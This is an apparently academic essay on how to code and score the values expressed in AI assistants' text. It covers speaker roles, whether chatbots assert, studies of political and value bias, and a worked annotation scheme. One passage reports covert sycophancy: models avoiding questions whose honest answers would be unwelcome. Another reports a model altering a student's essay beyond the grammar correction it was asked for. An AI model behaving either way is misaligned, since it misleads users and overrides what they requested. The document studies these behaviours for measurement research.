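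Assistants probably write most of their irony because a user asks for it, for example in a sarcastic review or a comic speech. The coder then has to decide both what the passage means and whose views it expresses.

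## Text written on request or in a role

Suppose the father from the bakery example asks an assistant for a slogan for his campaign against modernising the shop, and the assistant writes:

> Bread made by hand. A tradition worth fighting for.

The slogan's wording endorses tradition, since "worth fighting for" is openly positive and is neither hedged nor attributed to anyone. But the same assistant could write the heir a slogan in favour of modern ovens a minute later. A coder who sees only the slogan cannot tell whether the assistant is giving its own advice or supplying words for a client, and so needs to see the request as well.

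### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Forms of Talk* (1981), divided the everyday notion of a speaker into three roles:

- **Animator:** produces the words
- **Author:** chooses the sentiments and the words that express them
- **Principal:** is committed to what the words say

In ordinary conversation, one person usually fills all three roles. In an example from *Participation* (2004), three people fill them: a press secretary delivers a statement (animator), a speechwriter wrote it (author), and the head of state is responsible for it (principal). Goffman adds that storytellers embed other speakers in their own speech, so a character can be a principal inside a story even though the storyteller isn't committed to anything the character says.

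When a user asks for a text, the assistant is the animator because it produces the words on the screen. Who fills the other two roles depends on the task.

| Text | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| **An answer:** "I would keep baking by hand." | the assistant | the assistant, if it can be one |
| **An edited letter:** the father asks the assistant to correct his letter to a newspaper | the father, except where the assistant changes his words | the father |
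| **A persuasive essay:** a user asks for the case for tradition | the user chooses the side, and the assistant chooses the arguments and words | the user, if they adopt the essay as their own; nobody, if it is a debating exercise |
| **A fictional character:** a baker in a story says that machines ruin bread | the assistant, within the limits of the request | the baker, inside the story |

The roles can also change within a response. Goffman notes that people in committee meetings talk of "changing hats" when they start speaking in a different capacity. An assistant does something similar if it writes the slogan on the father's behalf and then adds, in its own voice, "You may want to check what the new ovens would save." A coder therefore has to assign the roles passage by passage.

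When assistants edit a text, they often change more than the user requested. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model told to correct only the grammar removed "perhaps" and added that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The edit turned a tentative view into a flat assertion and added praise for the cars. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes. Still, a coder who has the original essay can compare the two versions and attribute the additions to the assistant.

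Users may then adopt words they did not choose. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), whose main study had 1,501 writers, found that AI assistance made writers seem more opinionated to readers. The writers objected to many such distortions but routinely preferred the AI's text to their own and endorsed it as reflecting their views. A user can therefore be the principal of an evaluation that an assistant wrote.

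### Whether an assistant can be a principal

Philosophers disagree about whether an assistant can be committed to anything it writes, even in a direct answer. Most of their debate concerns assertion, which means stating that something is true. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give several reasons to think that chatbots assert. Informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's function. Chatbots also appear to switch between stating, asking, quoting and pretending, and they usually defend a statement when challenged or retract it when it turns out to be wrong. Critics reply that chatbots lack the understanding, beliefs, intentions or awareness of other minds that assertion requires.

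Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, base their objection on the social rules of assertion. They argue that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Williams and Bayne explain that sanction requires people to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots meet every condition except the last, because nothing suggests that chatbots have interests of their own. They compare these chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaint button. The thermometer responds to criticism but does not assert anything, because losing credibility does it no harm.

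Another approach assigns the commitment to a person or company. In 2013 the philosopher Philip Nickel compared machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says. This fits some systems well. Green and Michel, for example, discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind every fine it issues. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious person or company in that role, since no person takes part in producing its answers. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that a gap in responsibility also arises between speakers, because the commitments people make in speech are directed at one another.

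The proxy account is more plausible for general values that a developer deliberately trained its assistant to express, such as honesty, than for views about a particular case. If an assistant tells the heir that the bakery's traditions are worth keeping, it would be strange to conclude that the developer has taken a position on the bakery.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe, in which users treat the chatbot as a character who speaks. People can learn facts from such a game, just as someone can learn where an Italian town is by imagining Italy as a boot. Williams and Bayne object that this account makes chatbots too much like calculators. They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", which have some of the abilities that assertion requires and others only in part. They compare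 chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about their day.

These accounts concern statements of fact, but extending them to evaluations gives the sentence "the assistant endorses tradition" a different meaning on each.

| Account | What "the assistant endorses tradition" would mean |
|---|---|
| **Chatbots can assert** | The assistant is committed to tradition. |
| **Butlin and Viebahn** | The text has the form of an endorsement, but the assistant is committed to nothing. |
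| **Proxy assertion** | A person or company is committed to tradition through the assistant. |
| **Mallory's fictionalism** | The assistant is committed to tradition as a character in a game of make-believe. |
| **Proto-assertion** | The assistant has some of what commitment requires. |

Coders can stay neutral between these accounts by recording only whose voice a passage is in. Supporters of any account can agree that "I would keep the traditions" is in the assistant's voice and the slogan is in the father's. Even a fictionalist, who treats the assistant as a character, can distinguish it from a baker in a story it tells. "Endorsement by the assistant" can then mean an evaluation in the assistant's own voice, whichever account is correct.

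The claim "the assistant's answers often endorse tradition in its own voice" is compatible with every account in the table. Researchers give up this neutrality when they draw conclusions about the model or its developer. Butlin and Viebahn would deny that the model is committed to tradition, and the claim that the company endorses tradition requires some version of the proxy account.

### How assigned roles move value scores

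Value scores can change greatly when a model speaks for someone else. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, showed this with a method called CFProbe. They took 12 pairs of opposing values from Schwartz's theory, such as power and universalism, and wrote three scenarios for each pair. In one scenario, a country plans a project that would secure its dominance over a region but devastate ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o turned the scenarios into 1,440 questions. Ten models gave 14,800 responses to these questions and 40 questionnaire items.

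For some questions, the researchers simply asked the model what the people in the scenario should do. For others, they assigned it a role, such as a national strategist or an environmentalist. GPT-4o then gave each response two scores for each value at stake:

- **Similarity (1 to 6):** how much the author of the text resembles someone who lives by the value
- **Valence (−2 to +2):** how strongly the author criticises or defends the value

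The scores can differ. For example, an athlete who gives up everything for a record but calls ambition a curse acts on the value of achievement while criticising it.

The researchers expected the similarity score for a value to be highest when the role favoured it, lower when the model had no role, and lowest when the role opposed it. The scores followed this order in 93 of 100 model–value pairs. The other seven were four ties and three small reversals. The average gap between the favouring and opposing roles was 2.46 points, almost half the scale. The researchers also told two of the models to act as someone governed by a single value. That value then ranked first every time, even when it was power, which had ranked ninth for one model and tenth for the other.

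Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's expressed values are easy to steer. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models played their roles well and the judge scored the roles. The judge's instructions refer to "the author of the text", which could mean the model or the strategist it is playing. The researchers suggest that the two scores together can distinguish a model that simulates a value from one that consistently endorses it. But a convincing strategist both resembles someone who seeks power and defends power, so both scores rise even though the assistant has endorsed nothing in its own voice. Telling these cases apart would require a separate label for whether the model is writing as itself or in a role.

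Validation against human coders does not solve this problem. Three coders scored 150 of the responses. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.748 for similarity and 0.735 for valence, almost as well as the coders' scores correlated with one another (0.760 and 0.763). But if the coders also scored "the author of the text", they could have credited the model with the strategist's values just as the judge did. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so the judge's scores could correlate perfectly with the coders' even if every one were a point too high.

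Another part of the study assigned no roles, so it is better evidence about the models themselves. The researchers asked each model to analyse the claims that prioritising a value is essential for social progress and that it can cause harm. Power and conformity had average valence scores slightly below zero even in responses to the favourable claim. Self-direction and universalism stayed positive, at +0.57 and +0.79, in responses to the critical claim. Apart from the value's name, each request was worded the same way for every value, so the request alone can't explain these differences, although the judge's scoring tendencies might contribute to them.

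### Voice in tests of political opinion

Researchers who test models for political bias also have to separate a model's opinions from those it reports or writes on request. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political perspectives each. OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for five kinds of bias. "Personal political expression" covers political opinions that the model presents as its own instead of attributing them to others. "Asymmetric coverage" covers one-sided answers, unless the user asked for one side. The other three are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, and refusing to answer without good reason.

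The main prompt in *Values in the Wild* has no equivalent of either rule. Scoring personal opinions separately was useful because they were among the three most common forms of bias OpenAI found. On a scale from 0 to 1, the older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT gives an opinion when politics comes up. OpenAI graded its own models with its own model. It checked the grader against reference answers but gives no figure for its agreement with people.

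The exception for requested text also leaves a gap, because an assistant might write a stronger essay for one side than for the other. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, study writing requests directly. They took 3,916 templates from real users' requests, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues. Each issue appears in a neutral, a positive and a negative version ("capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"), which gives about 2.49 million prompts. The researchers define two kinds of bias:

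- **Default stance bias:** the model consistently takes a particular stance when the user has not asked for one
- **Distorted stance bias:** the model consistently fails to express the stance the user asked for

They tested eight models from 2024 on 1,000 of the templates. Another model labelled each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal. People found the labels easy to apply, as two annotators disagreed on only 14 of 500 texts. The labelling model was less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.77, but it mostly confused "only" with "mostly" and almost never mistook support for opposition.

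With neutral requests, every model took the same stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those the stance was clearly positive or negative. In Goffman's terms, these results describe the model as an author. A user who asks for a blog post about capitalism leaves the sentiment to the model, but may still publish the post and answer for it. A study that counts these default stances together with endorsements in the assistant's own voice therefore conflates two different things.

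### What willingness and open choices reveal

A model's willingness to write a text on request reveals little about its values, though Huang and colleagues argued that willingness to write prayers does reveal something. In IssueBench, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote positively about 167 of the 212 issues when asked for a positive text, and negatively about 197 when asked for a negative one, so it must have argued both sides of at least 152 issues.

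A refusal is more informative when the model refuses only one side of an issue. Llama-3.1-8B usually refused positive requests on 24 issues and negative requests on four. Many of the 24 were probably among the 25 issues about crime or hateful ideologies, on which most people would want a model to take a side. Such refusals show a limit on what the model will write, but not which value lies behind it or whether the model is just following a safety rule.

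The reply is stronger when it is based on the choices that users leave open. If a user asks for a bakery slogan without saying what to emphasise, the assistant has to choose between tradition, freshness, price and other qualities. Röttger and colleagues provide evidence that such choices partly reflect the model. When users asked for texts about China's political system, Qwen-2.5-72B, the only model in the comparison from a mainly Chinese developer, most often wrote positively, while the others tended to be more negative. The requests were identical, so the difference must come from the models.

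A model's defaults can also affect text that a user has specified. The more positively GPT-4o-mini wrote about an issue by default, the less often it produced a purely negative text on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). It also tended to mention the opposing view without being asked, on 77 issues when the request was for a positive text and on 86 when it was for a negative one. A coder could treat these additions as the assistant's own choices, like the words it adds when editing a letter.

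A model's default stance can also be neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a model. Extensive use of the model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

Fiction is a harder test because the user specifies a character's values in advance. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play the characters in 40 stories, starting partway through the plot. Whenever a character faced a consequential choice, the researchers also had the model choose without the character's personality and goals, keeping only basic facts such as name, location and memories. A judge model labelled how forcefully each version acted, from giving way to "crossing a line" through force,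 threats, theft or deception.

The model's default action already fitted the character at about three-quarters of the 2,824 choices in the main analysis. The personality demonstrably changed the action to a fitting one at only 7% to 18% of choices, depending on the model. The default was too weak for the character at about one choice in six and too strong at one in ten. The stories also tended to stall, and only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas the human authors had resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 originals.

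These results suggest that models bring a shared caution to the characters they play. The evidence for a firm upper limit is weaker. When a character called for crossing a line, the model chose something milder 20% of the time, compared with at most 3% for the three mildest kinds of action. But crossing a line is the most extreme action on the scale, so any departure from it has to be milder. The models still crossed the line in the other 80% of cases.

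*Many Are My Names* (2026) separated a model's internal activity into recognisable features and found that four role-play characters kept a substantial core of the features associated with the ordinary assistant. A character's voice in the text therefore need not correspond to a separate speaker inside the model, and a voice label should be read only as a description of the text.

The choices a model makes when a request leaves them open are evidence of its tendencies, but a tendency alone doesn't establish a value. Caution in a story could reflect the values of security or conformity, or just a trained habit of avoiding violent scenes. Genre also affects these choices. Bakery slogans often appeal to tradition whoever writes them, so a single slogan about tradition is very weak evidence of what the assistant values. There would be much better evidence that an assistant favours tradition if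 it chose tradition far more often than other assistants given the same open requests, for both bakeries and software companies.

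## From an evaluation to a named value

Suppose the heir plans to borrow heavily for new ovens, and the assistant answers, "The plan is reckless." The assistant is evaluating the plan negatively in its own voice, but neither appraisal theory nor stance theory identifies the value behind that evaluation. "Reckless" means that someone is taking too little care over a risk. The word doesn't specify what is at risk or why that matters, though the assistant's next sentence might.

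| Next sentence | Value on Schwartz's list |
|---|---|
| "You could lose the shop and your home." | security |
| "Six people depend on you for their wages." | benevolence |
| "Nobody in this trade borrows that much in their first year." | conformity |

Many people would call the value in the second row responsibility. Schwartz's list includes being responsible under benevolence, not as a separate value, so the name a coder chooses also depends on which list they use.

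### The belief that links a value to an evaluation

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) explains that people judge something good or bad by considering whether it helps or hinders what they value. An evaluation therefore depends on a value and a belief about consequences, and both may be unstated in the text.

The same evaluation can come from different values. Schwartz gives the example of people who choose "protecting freedom of speech" as the most important goal for their society. Most of them are presumably open-minded and tolerant, but an intolerant member of a fringe group might choose it too, out of fear of the government. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer people's value priorities from their opinions on specific questions. Researchers would need opinions on many different subjects, and even then they might find no consistent pattern.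 Surveys rarely have room for that many questions. Thousands of answers from a language model give researchers a better basis for inferring its values than a coder has with a single answer.

The same value can also lead to opposite evaluations. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that people who value nature will favour electric cars if they believe the cars are better for the environment, and oppose them if they believe the cars are worse for it. The study tested this idea on 1,724 people, who read short descriptions that presented a behaviour as serving a value, as working against it, or neutrally. People's beliefs about how the behaviour related to the value determined whether the value made them more or less favourable to the behaviour.

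At the bakery, security could count against the loan because the heir might lose their home, or in favour of it because the old ovens are a fire hazard. A coder who assumes that caution about debt means security and enthusiasm for new equipment means stimulation would get the second case wrong.

The best evidence for a value is therefore the reason the assistant gives. Without a stated reason, coders have to supply the linking belief themselves, and people in different places may supply different ones. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite research which found that saving water was a typical example of environmentalism in Brazil but not in the United Kingdom, and that the reverse was true of choosing greener transport. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, also found that students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom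 differed in the behaviour they associated with the same values.

### Fixed lists and lists built from the data

Coders can choose a value's name from a fixed list or make up a name that fits the text. If two studies both use a fixed list, such as Schwartz's ten values, researchers can compare the models they tested with each other and with the many people who have answered Schwartz's questionnaires. A fixed list also lets coders share rules for difficult boundaries. Webis' *Human Value Detection 2024*, the guide to a competition on finding values in text, separates benevolence from universalism by who benefits, so helping one's family counts as benevolence and helping a social group or people in general counts as universalism. The guide also warns that a mention of costs or budgets does not by itself express the value of power over resources.

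The main drawback of a fixed list is that it can hide distinctions that matter for assistants. Schwartz places honesty and loyalty under benevolence, but an assistant has to choose between them if a user asks for help covering up a friend's lie. The benevolence score would be the same whichever value it chose.

Some values may not fit Schwartz's list of ten. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models (2025)* derived five broad values for language models: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Across the models tested, self-competence correlated 0.66 with Schwartz's achievement, and social responsibility correlated 0.65 with benevolence. Rationality correlated no higher than 0.47 with any of the ten. A study that used only Schwartz's list could therefore miss much of how models differ in rationality.

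Lists built from the data avoid this problem because a coder can write "rationality" or "responsibility" whenever it fits. But coders may choose different names for the same value, such as "prudence" and "financial caution", so researchers have to decide which names to merge before they calculate agreement or compare models. Anthropic's researchers did this when they turned the labels from *Values in the Wild* into a fixed list for their follow-up study.

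Researchers can also combine the methods. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, extract statements of value from texts and then assess whether other texts agree or conflict with them. Another compromise is a fixed list made for language models. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, use 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, that an earlier project drew from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a list is better suited to testing whether models follow their developers' principles than to discovering values the developers did not intend.

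A longer fixed list is more precise but harder to apply. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate social media posts for the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory, and agreement was low. For example, everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it expressed concern for all people and not tradition. They disagreed about humility, because some read the post as a reminder not to judge others too quickly. Epstein and colleagues argue that both readings are valid, so they trained a model to predict each person's labels instead of a single correct answer.

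### Which values people and models confuse

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* tested how reliably people and models can choose among Schwartz's ten values. The researchers used 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. They kept only texts for which two language models had independently chosen the same value, and used that value as the reference label. This selection favours clear examples, so ordinary text would probably be harder to classify.

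Twelve annotators had a guide with definitions and examples. Each text went to two of them, who each chose its most prominent value. The two chose the same value for 62.4% of texts (κ = 0.582) and both chose the reference label for 61.1%, so when they agreed, they almost always matched the reference. Many of the disagreements may come from texts that express two values, since annotators had to pick one.

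The researchers then gave the texts to 21 models and analysed the 20 that reliably followed the answer format. The models saw only the names of the values, without definitions. Their first choice matched the reference label for 68.3% of texts, and one of their top three choices matched it for 89.2%. About half of their errors confused neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as expected by chance. For several of these pairs, the models mistook one value for the other more often than the reverse.

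| Reference value | Value the models chose instead | Share of texts | Share for the reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| universalism | benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| stimulation | hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| conformity | security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| tradition | conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Errors in one direction distort value scores because they don't cancel out. Tradition was the reference label for 10% of the texts, but the models chose it for only 6.7%. If a model judge with this bias coded the bakery conversations, the assistant would look less attached to tradition and more concerned with obedience than it is.

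The researchers examined 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same mistake. The models tended to read concern for everyone as care for particular people, and inherited customs as obedience. Stance coding could help with the first mistake because it already records whom or what an evaluation is about. The researchers also recommend prompts that draw attention to this target, but did not test them.

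Merging the ten values into Schwartz's four broad groups raised accuracy to 82.0% but did not remove the bias. The models still overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation, the group that contains tradition, by 3.0. Asking for the broad group first and then the narrower value has a different risk, because early errors can carry over to the narrower labels (*Beyond Independent Labels*, 2026).

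The errors also varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B usually mistook hedonism for stimulation, and Granite-3.3-8B usually did the opposite. Two studies could therefore report different values for the same assistant just because they used different judges.

In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) spread each argument in a debate across all ten values instead of assigning it to just one. A model scores the argument from 0 to 1 on each value, and the researchers divide each score by the total. If "The plan is reckless, and your staff depend on you" scores 0.8 for security, 0.4 for benevolence and 0 for the rest, its shares are 0.67 for security and 0.33 for benevolence.

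The shares preserve a second value that a single label would discard, but they don't show how strongly the text expresses either value. Low scores such as 0.2 and 0.1 can produce the same shares as much higher scores. An even spread is also ambiguous, because the text might appeal to several values or the model's classification might be uncertain. Li and colleagues found that individual turns in AI-written debates spread across more values than turns in human debates on the same topics. Part of that difference could come from vaguer wording in the AI-written turns, which is harder to classify.

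### Attained and constrained values

Software entered in the ValueEval 2024 competition had to identify which of Schwartz's 19 values each sentence referred to, then decide whether the sentence presented that value as attained or constrained. For example, a sentence about making streets safer presents security as attained, and one about rising crime presents it as constrained. The data, described by Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2024) in *Overview of Touché 2024*, are 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. More than 70 value scholars labelled them. Agreement between the labellers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.546 before the team leaders settled disagreements, and it ranged from 0.367 for German to 0.696 for Greek.

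| | Naming the value (F1) | Attained or constrained (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Best entry** | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| **Random guessing** | 0.06 | 0.52 |

Naming the value was clearly the harder task. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the second task has only two possible answers and the organisers scored it only on values the sentence contained. Results also varied by value, with the best entry scoring 0.63 for protecting nature and 0 for humility, which appeared in only 0.2% of sentences. Most entries used small models trained for the task, and current models might do much better.

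The labels "attained" and "constrained" describe what happens to a value, not whether the speaker supports or opposes it. In an example from Yunis (2024), *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024*, relatives of people who had died say that they hoped for justice and did not get it. The correct label is "constrained", although the speakers plainly want justice. Similarly, an assistant discussing the heir's freedom to run the bakery could support or oppose that freedom, and in either case could present it as attained or constrained.

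| Sentence | What happens to freedom | The assistant's position on freedom |
|---|---|---|
| "The new lease lets you set your own hours." | attained | none |
| "Happily, the new lease lets you set your own hours." | attained | endorses it |
| "The new lease dictates your hours." | constrained | none |
| "The new lease dictates your hours, and no owner should accept that." | constrained | endorses it |
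| "The new lease dictates your hours, and you have had too much freedom already." | constrained | favours less of it |

If a researcher treated "constrained" as opposition, an assistant that often objected to injustice would seem to oppose justice. "Attained" is also a poor substitute for endorsement, because it covers both what is and what should be. "Owners are free to set their hours" and "Owners should be free to set their hours" would get the same label, but only the second expresses support for that freedom. Researchers can still use the ValueEval labels if they record the writer's position separately.

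### Values shown by selection

Sometimes an assistant favours an option without evaluating it. If a user asks what to do with a bonus, the assistant might write:

> Put three months' expenses into savings. If anything is left, book the trip.

The advice contains no praise for saving or criticism of travel, but it puts saving first. It may invoke a favourable attitude to saving, and *Values in the Wild* would probably count a value such as financial security as demonstrated.

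The argument for counting such values comes from revealed preference theory. In 1938 Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), choosing X when Y was available shows that X is at least as good as Y for the chooser. This approach suits values because they matter most when they conflict. Schwartz (2022) notes that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, so a study that counted only stated values would miss many that guide behaviour.

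Choices can also show tendencies that a model would be unlikely to state. *Alignment Revisited (2025)* compared models' stated principles with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that those scenarios were hypothetical, so the models' choices had no consequences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks or questions and then work on the one they chose. All 20 strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, a tendency Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy.

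The main objection is that a choice can have many causes besides a value, including beliefs. The assistant might put savings first because it believes an unexpected bill would otherwise force the user to cancel the trip, in which case the advice serves the goal of travel. The models that avoided unwelcome truths might have done so to spare people's feelings, or out of a habit from training that has little to do with any value.

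The available options matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a polite guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Someone who saw only the first choice might conclude that the guest dislikes apples.

Even the order of the options can affect the choice. Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position. They randomised the order and estimated the bias separately, so they could remove it from their results. A coder who has only a single piece of advice about a bonus can't make that correction.

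Mahajan and colleagues show how much inferred values can depend on which answers a model is allowed to give. They asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract and to choose between actions in moral dilemmas, then measured the correlation between the value rankings from the two tasks. When the models had to choose one option in both tasks, the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the models could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract comparisons, because this removed weak preferences from the ranking. When they could also give those answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.

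In free text, an assistant can leave the choice open by writing "It depends on how secure your job is." A coder who treats the first option it mentions as its preference records a choice the assistant did not make. A choice is better evidence of a value when researchers can rule out other causes. They could reverse the order of savings and travel in the user's question, or say that the user already has a year's expenses saved. If the assistant still put saving first in both cases, neither the order of the options nor the lack of an emergency fund could explain its advice.

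## A coding scheme and the score it produces

Coders need a standard way to write down each evaluation, so that other people can check their decisions and researchers can count the results. Imagine that a user is campaigning against a proposed ban on fireworks at a town festival. The user asks an assistant for its opinion and for a slogan, and the assistant answers:

> Supporters call the fireworks a cherished tradition. Opponents claim that the noise is cruel to animals. Veterinary research shows that fireworks cause animals serious distress. If tradition matters most to you, a permit system may suit the town. I think the council should protect the animals. Here is your slogan: "Keep our tradition alive."

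Three sentences bring up tradition and three bring up animal welfare, so a count of mentions gives a tie.

### One record for each evaluation

A record can combine the distinctions from appraisal theory and stance theory with the name of the value. This is the record for the second sentence.

| Field | What the coder records | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Text span** | the shortest wording that conveys the whole evaluation | "cruel to animals" |
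| **Target** | what the evaluation is about | the noise |
| **Attitude and polarity** | affect, judgement or appreciation; positive or negative | judgement, negative |
| **Source** | whose evaluation it is | the opponents |
| **Engagement category** | how the writer treats the claim | distance |
| **Voice** | whom the passage speaks for | the assistant |
| **Value** | the standard behind the evaluation | animal welfare |
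| **Inscribed or invoked** | whether a word carries the attitude or the reader supplies it | inscribed |

The coder uses these fields to work out the assistant's position on the value: +1 if it endorses the value in its own voice, −1 if it rejects the value, and 0 if it does neither. The position here is 0, because the assistant only reports what opponents claim. Polarity can't replace position, because "cruel" is negative about the noise, but anyone who endorsed the sentence would be supporting animal welfare.

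The scheme is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it as a whole. Researchers have tested some of its parts separately, mostly on news and other published writing. Even if every part worked well alone, the whole scheme might not, because a mistake in coding the voice or source leads to a mistake in coding the position later.

### The order of decisions

The MPQA guide advises annotators to go through a text sentence by sentence, dealing with the writer's own attitudes before those of the people the writer mentions. A value coder can use a similar order, but needs to settle the question of voice first:

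1. Read the user's request and the whole answer, and mark whose voice each passage is in.
2. Mark each evaluation, and note whether it is inscribed or invoked.
3. Record the target, the attitude and its polarity.
4. Record the source.
5. Record the engagement category, and note any condition, question or negation that affects the evaluation.
6. Name the value, relying on the reason the text gives if there is one.
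7. Record the assistant's position as +1, 0 or −1.

At step 2, the span has to include any negation. *Enhanced Evaluative Language Annotation through Refined Theoretical Framework and Workflow* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of research that "does not yield definitive clues". A coder who marked only "definitive" would wrongly record praise.

Their rules also help at step 3, when the target is something people have made or done. The coder marks the evaluation as a judgement if the target can be traced to particular people and the evaluation keeps its meaning when applied to them. For example, "cruel" is a judgement when applied to the noise, because it implies that the people who set off the fireworks are cruel. "Cherished" is an appreciation, because people can cherish the fireworks without cherishing whoever set them off.

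When two labels still seem equally plausible, the coder should write "unclear" instead of guessing. MPQA has separate fields for doubts about the source, the target and the attitude. Researchers can calculate each score twice, first counting unclear positions as 0 and then as endorsements. If 100 answers contain ten clear endorsements of tradition and six unclear positions on it, the endorsement rate is between 10% and 16%.

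### The fireworks answer, coded

| Sentence | Source | Engagement | Voice | Value | Assistant's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Supporters call…" | supporters | acknowledge | assistant | tradition | 0 |
| "Opponents claim…" | opponents | distance | assistant | animal welfare | 0 |
| "Veterinary research shows…" | the research and the assistant | endorse in the appraisal sense | assistant | animal welfare, invoked | 0, or +1 if invoked attitude counts |
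| "If tradition matters most to you…" | the user, hypothetically | entertain | assistant | tradition | 0 |
| "I think the council should…" | the assistant | entertain | assistant | animal welfare | +1 |
| "Keep our tradition alive." | the user | bare command | user | tradition | 0 |

The assistant supports only animal welfare in its own voice. It brings up tradition only by attributing that value to supporters, making it a condition, and putting it in a slogan for the user. *VAL-Bench* would credit the answer with both values, because its coding prompt counts even a mention of a value as support.

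Two of the entries depend on rules that another researcher might reject. The third sentence states a fact about distress, so its attitude towards the fireworks is invoked and adds to the score only if the scheme counts invoked attitudes.

The fifth sentence has no adjective such as "cruel", so a strict coder could call its attitude invoked as well. The table counts a recommendation as inscribed if it names what it is meant to protect. Under the stricter rule, the answer would contain no inscribed endorsement. The engagement category does not help, because "entertain" also covers the much weaker "may" in the fourth sentence.

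### Writing and testing the manual

Rules like these belong in a coding manual, and Fuoli offers a good model for writing and testing one. His method rests on three principles: account for every choice, refine the guidelines until reliability stops improving, and always report the reliability reached. It has seven steps:

1. **Define the scope.** Choose the categories that the research question needs, after trying them on a sample of the texts. Finer categories take longer to apply.
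2. **Choose and set up annotation software.** Some programs can't mark an evaluation that other words interrupt.
3. **Draft a manual for this kind of text.** Include definitions, examples, and rules for ambiguous cases and for how much text to mark. Describe the purpose and audience of the texts if these affect how coders should read them.
4. **Assess reliability.** Coders first label the same sample twice, some time apart, to see whether they agree with themselves. Then independent coders label the same sample, and the researcher compares their results.
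5. **Refine the manual.** Use the disagreements to find unclear rules, then return to step 4 and test again.
6. **Annotate the whole collection.** Finding evaluations and classifying them in separate passes reduces the strain on coders.
7. **Analyse the results.**

Fuoli and Charlotte Hommerberg used the method in *Optimizing transparency, reliability and replicability* to compare letters to shareholders from the heads of BP and four competing oil companies before and after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Their coders disagreed about how to classify "we believe" in phrases such as "a performance that we believe does not reflect our company's potential". A manual for coding language model text would need a rule for the same phrase.

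The coding scheme would also need a rule for evaluations of things that have not happened. Fuoli contrasts a company that has been "playing a leading role" with one that aims to do so. Only the first description openly praises what the company has done. Similarly, "The council has been fair" praises the council, but "The council could be fair" does not.

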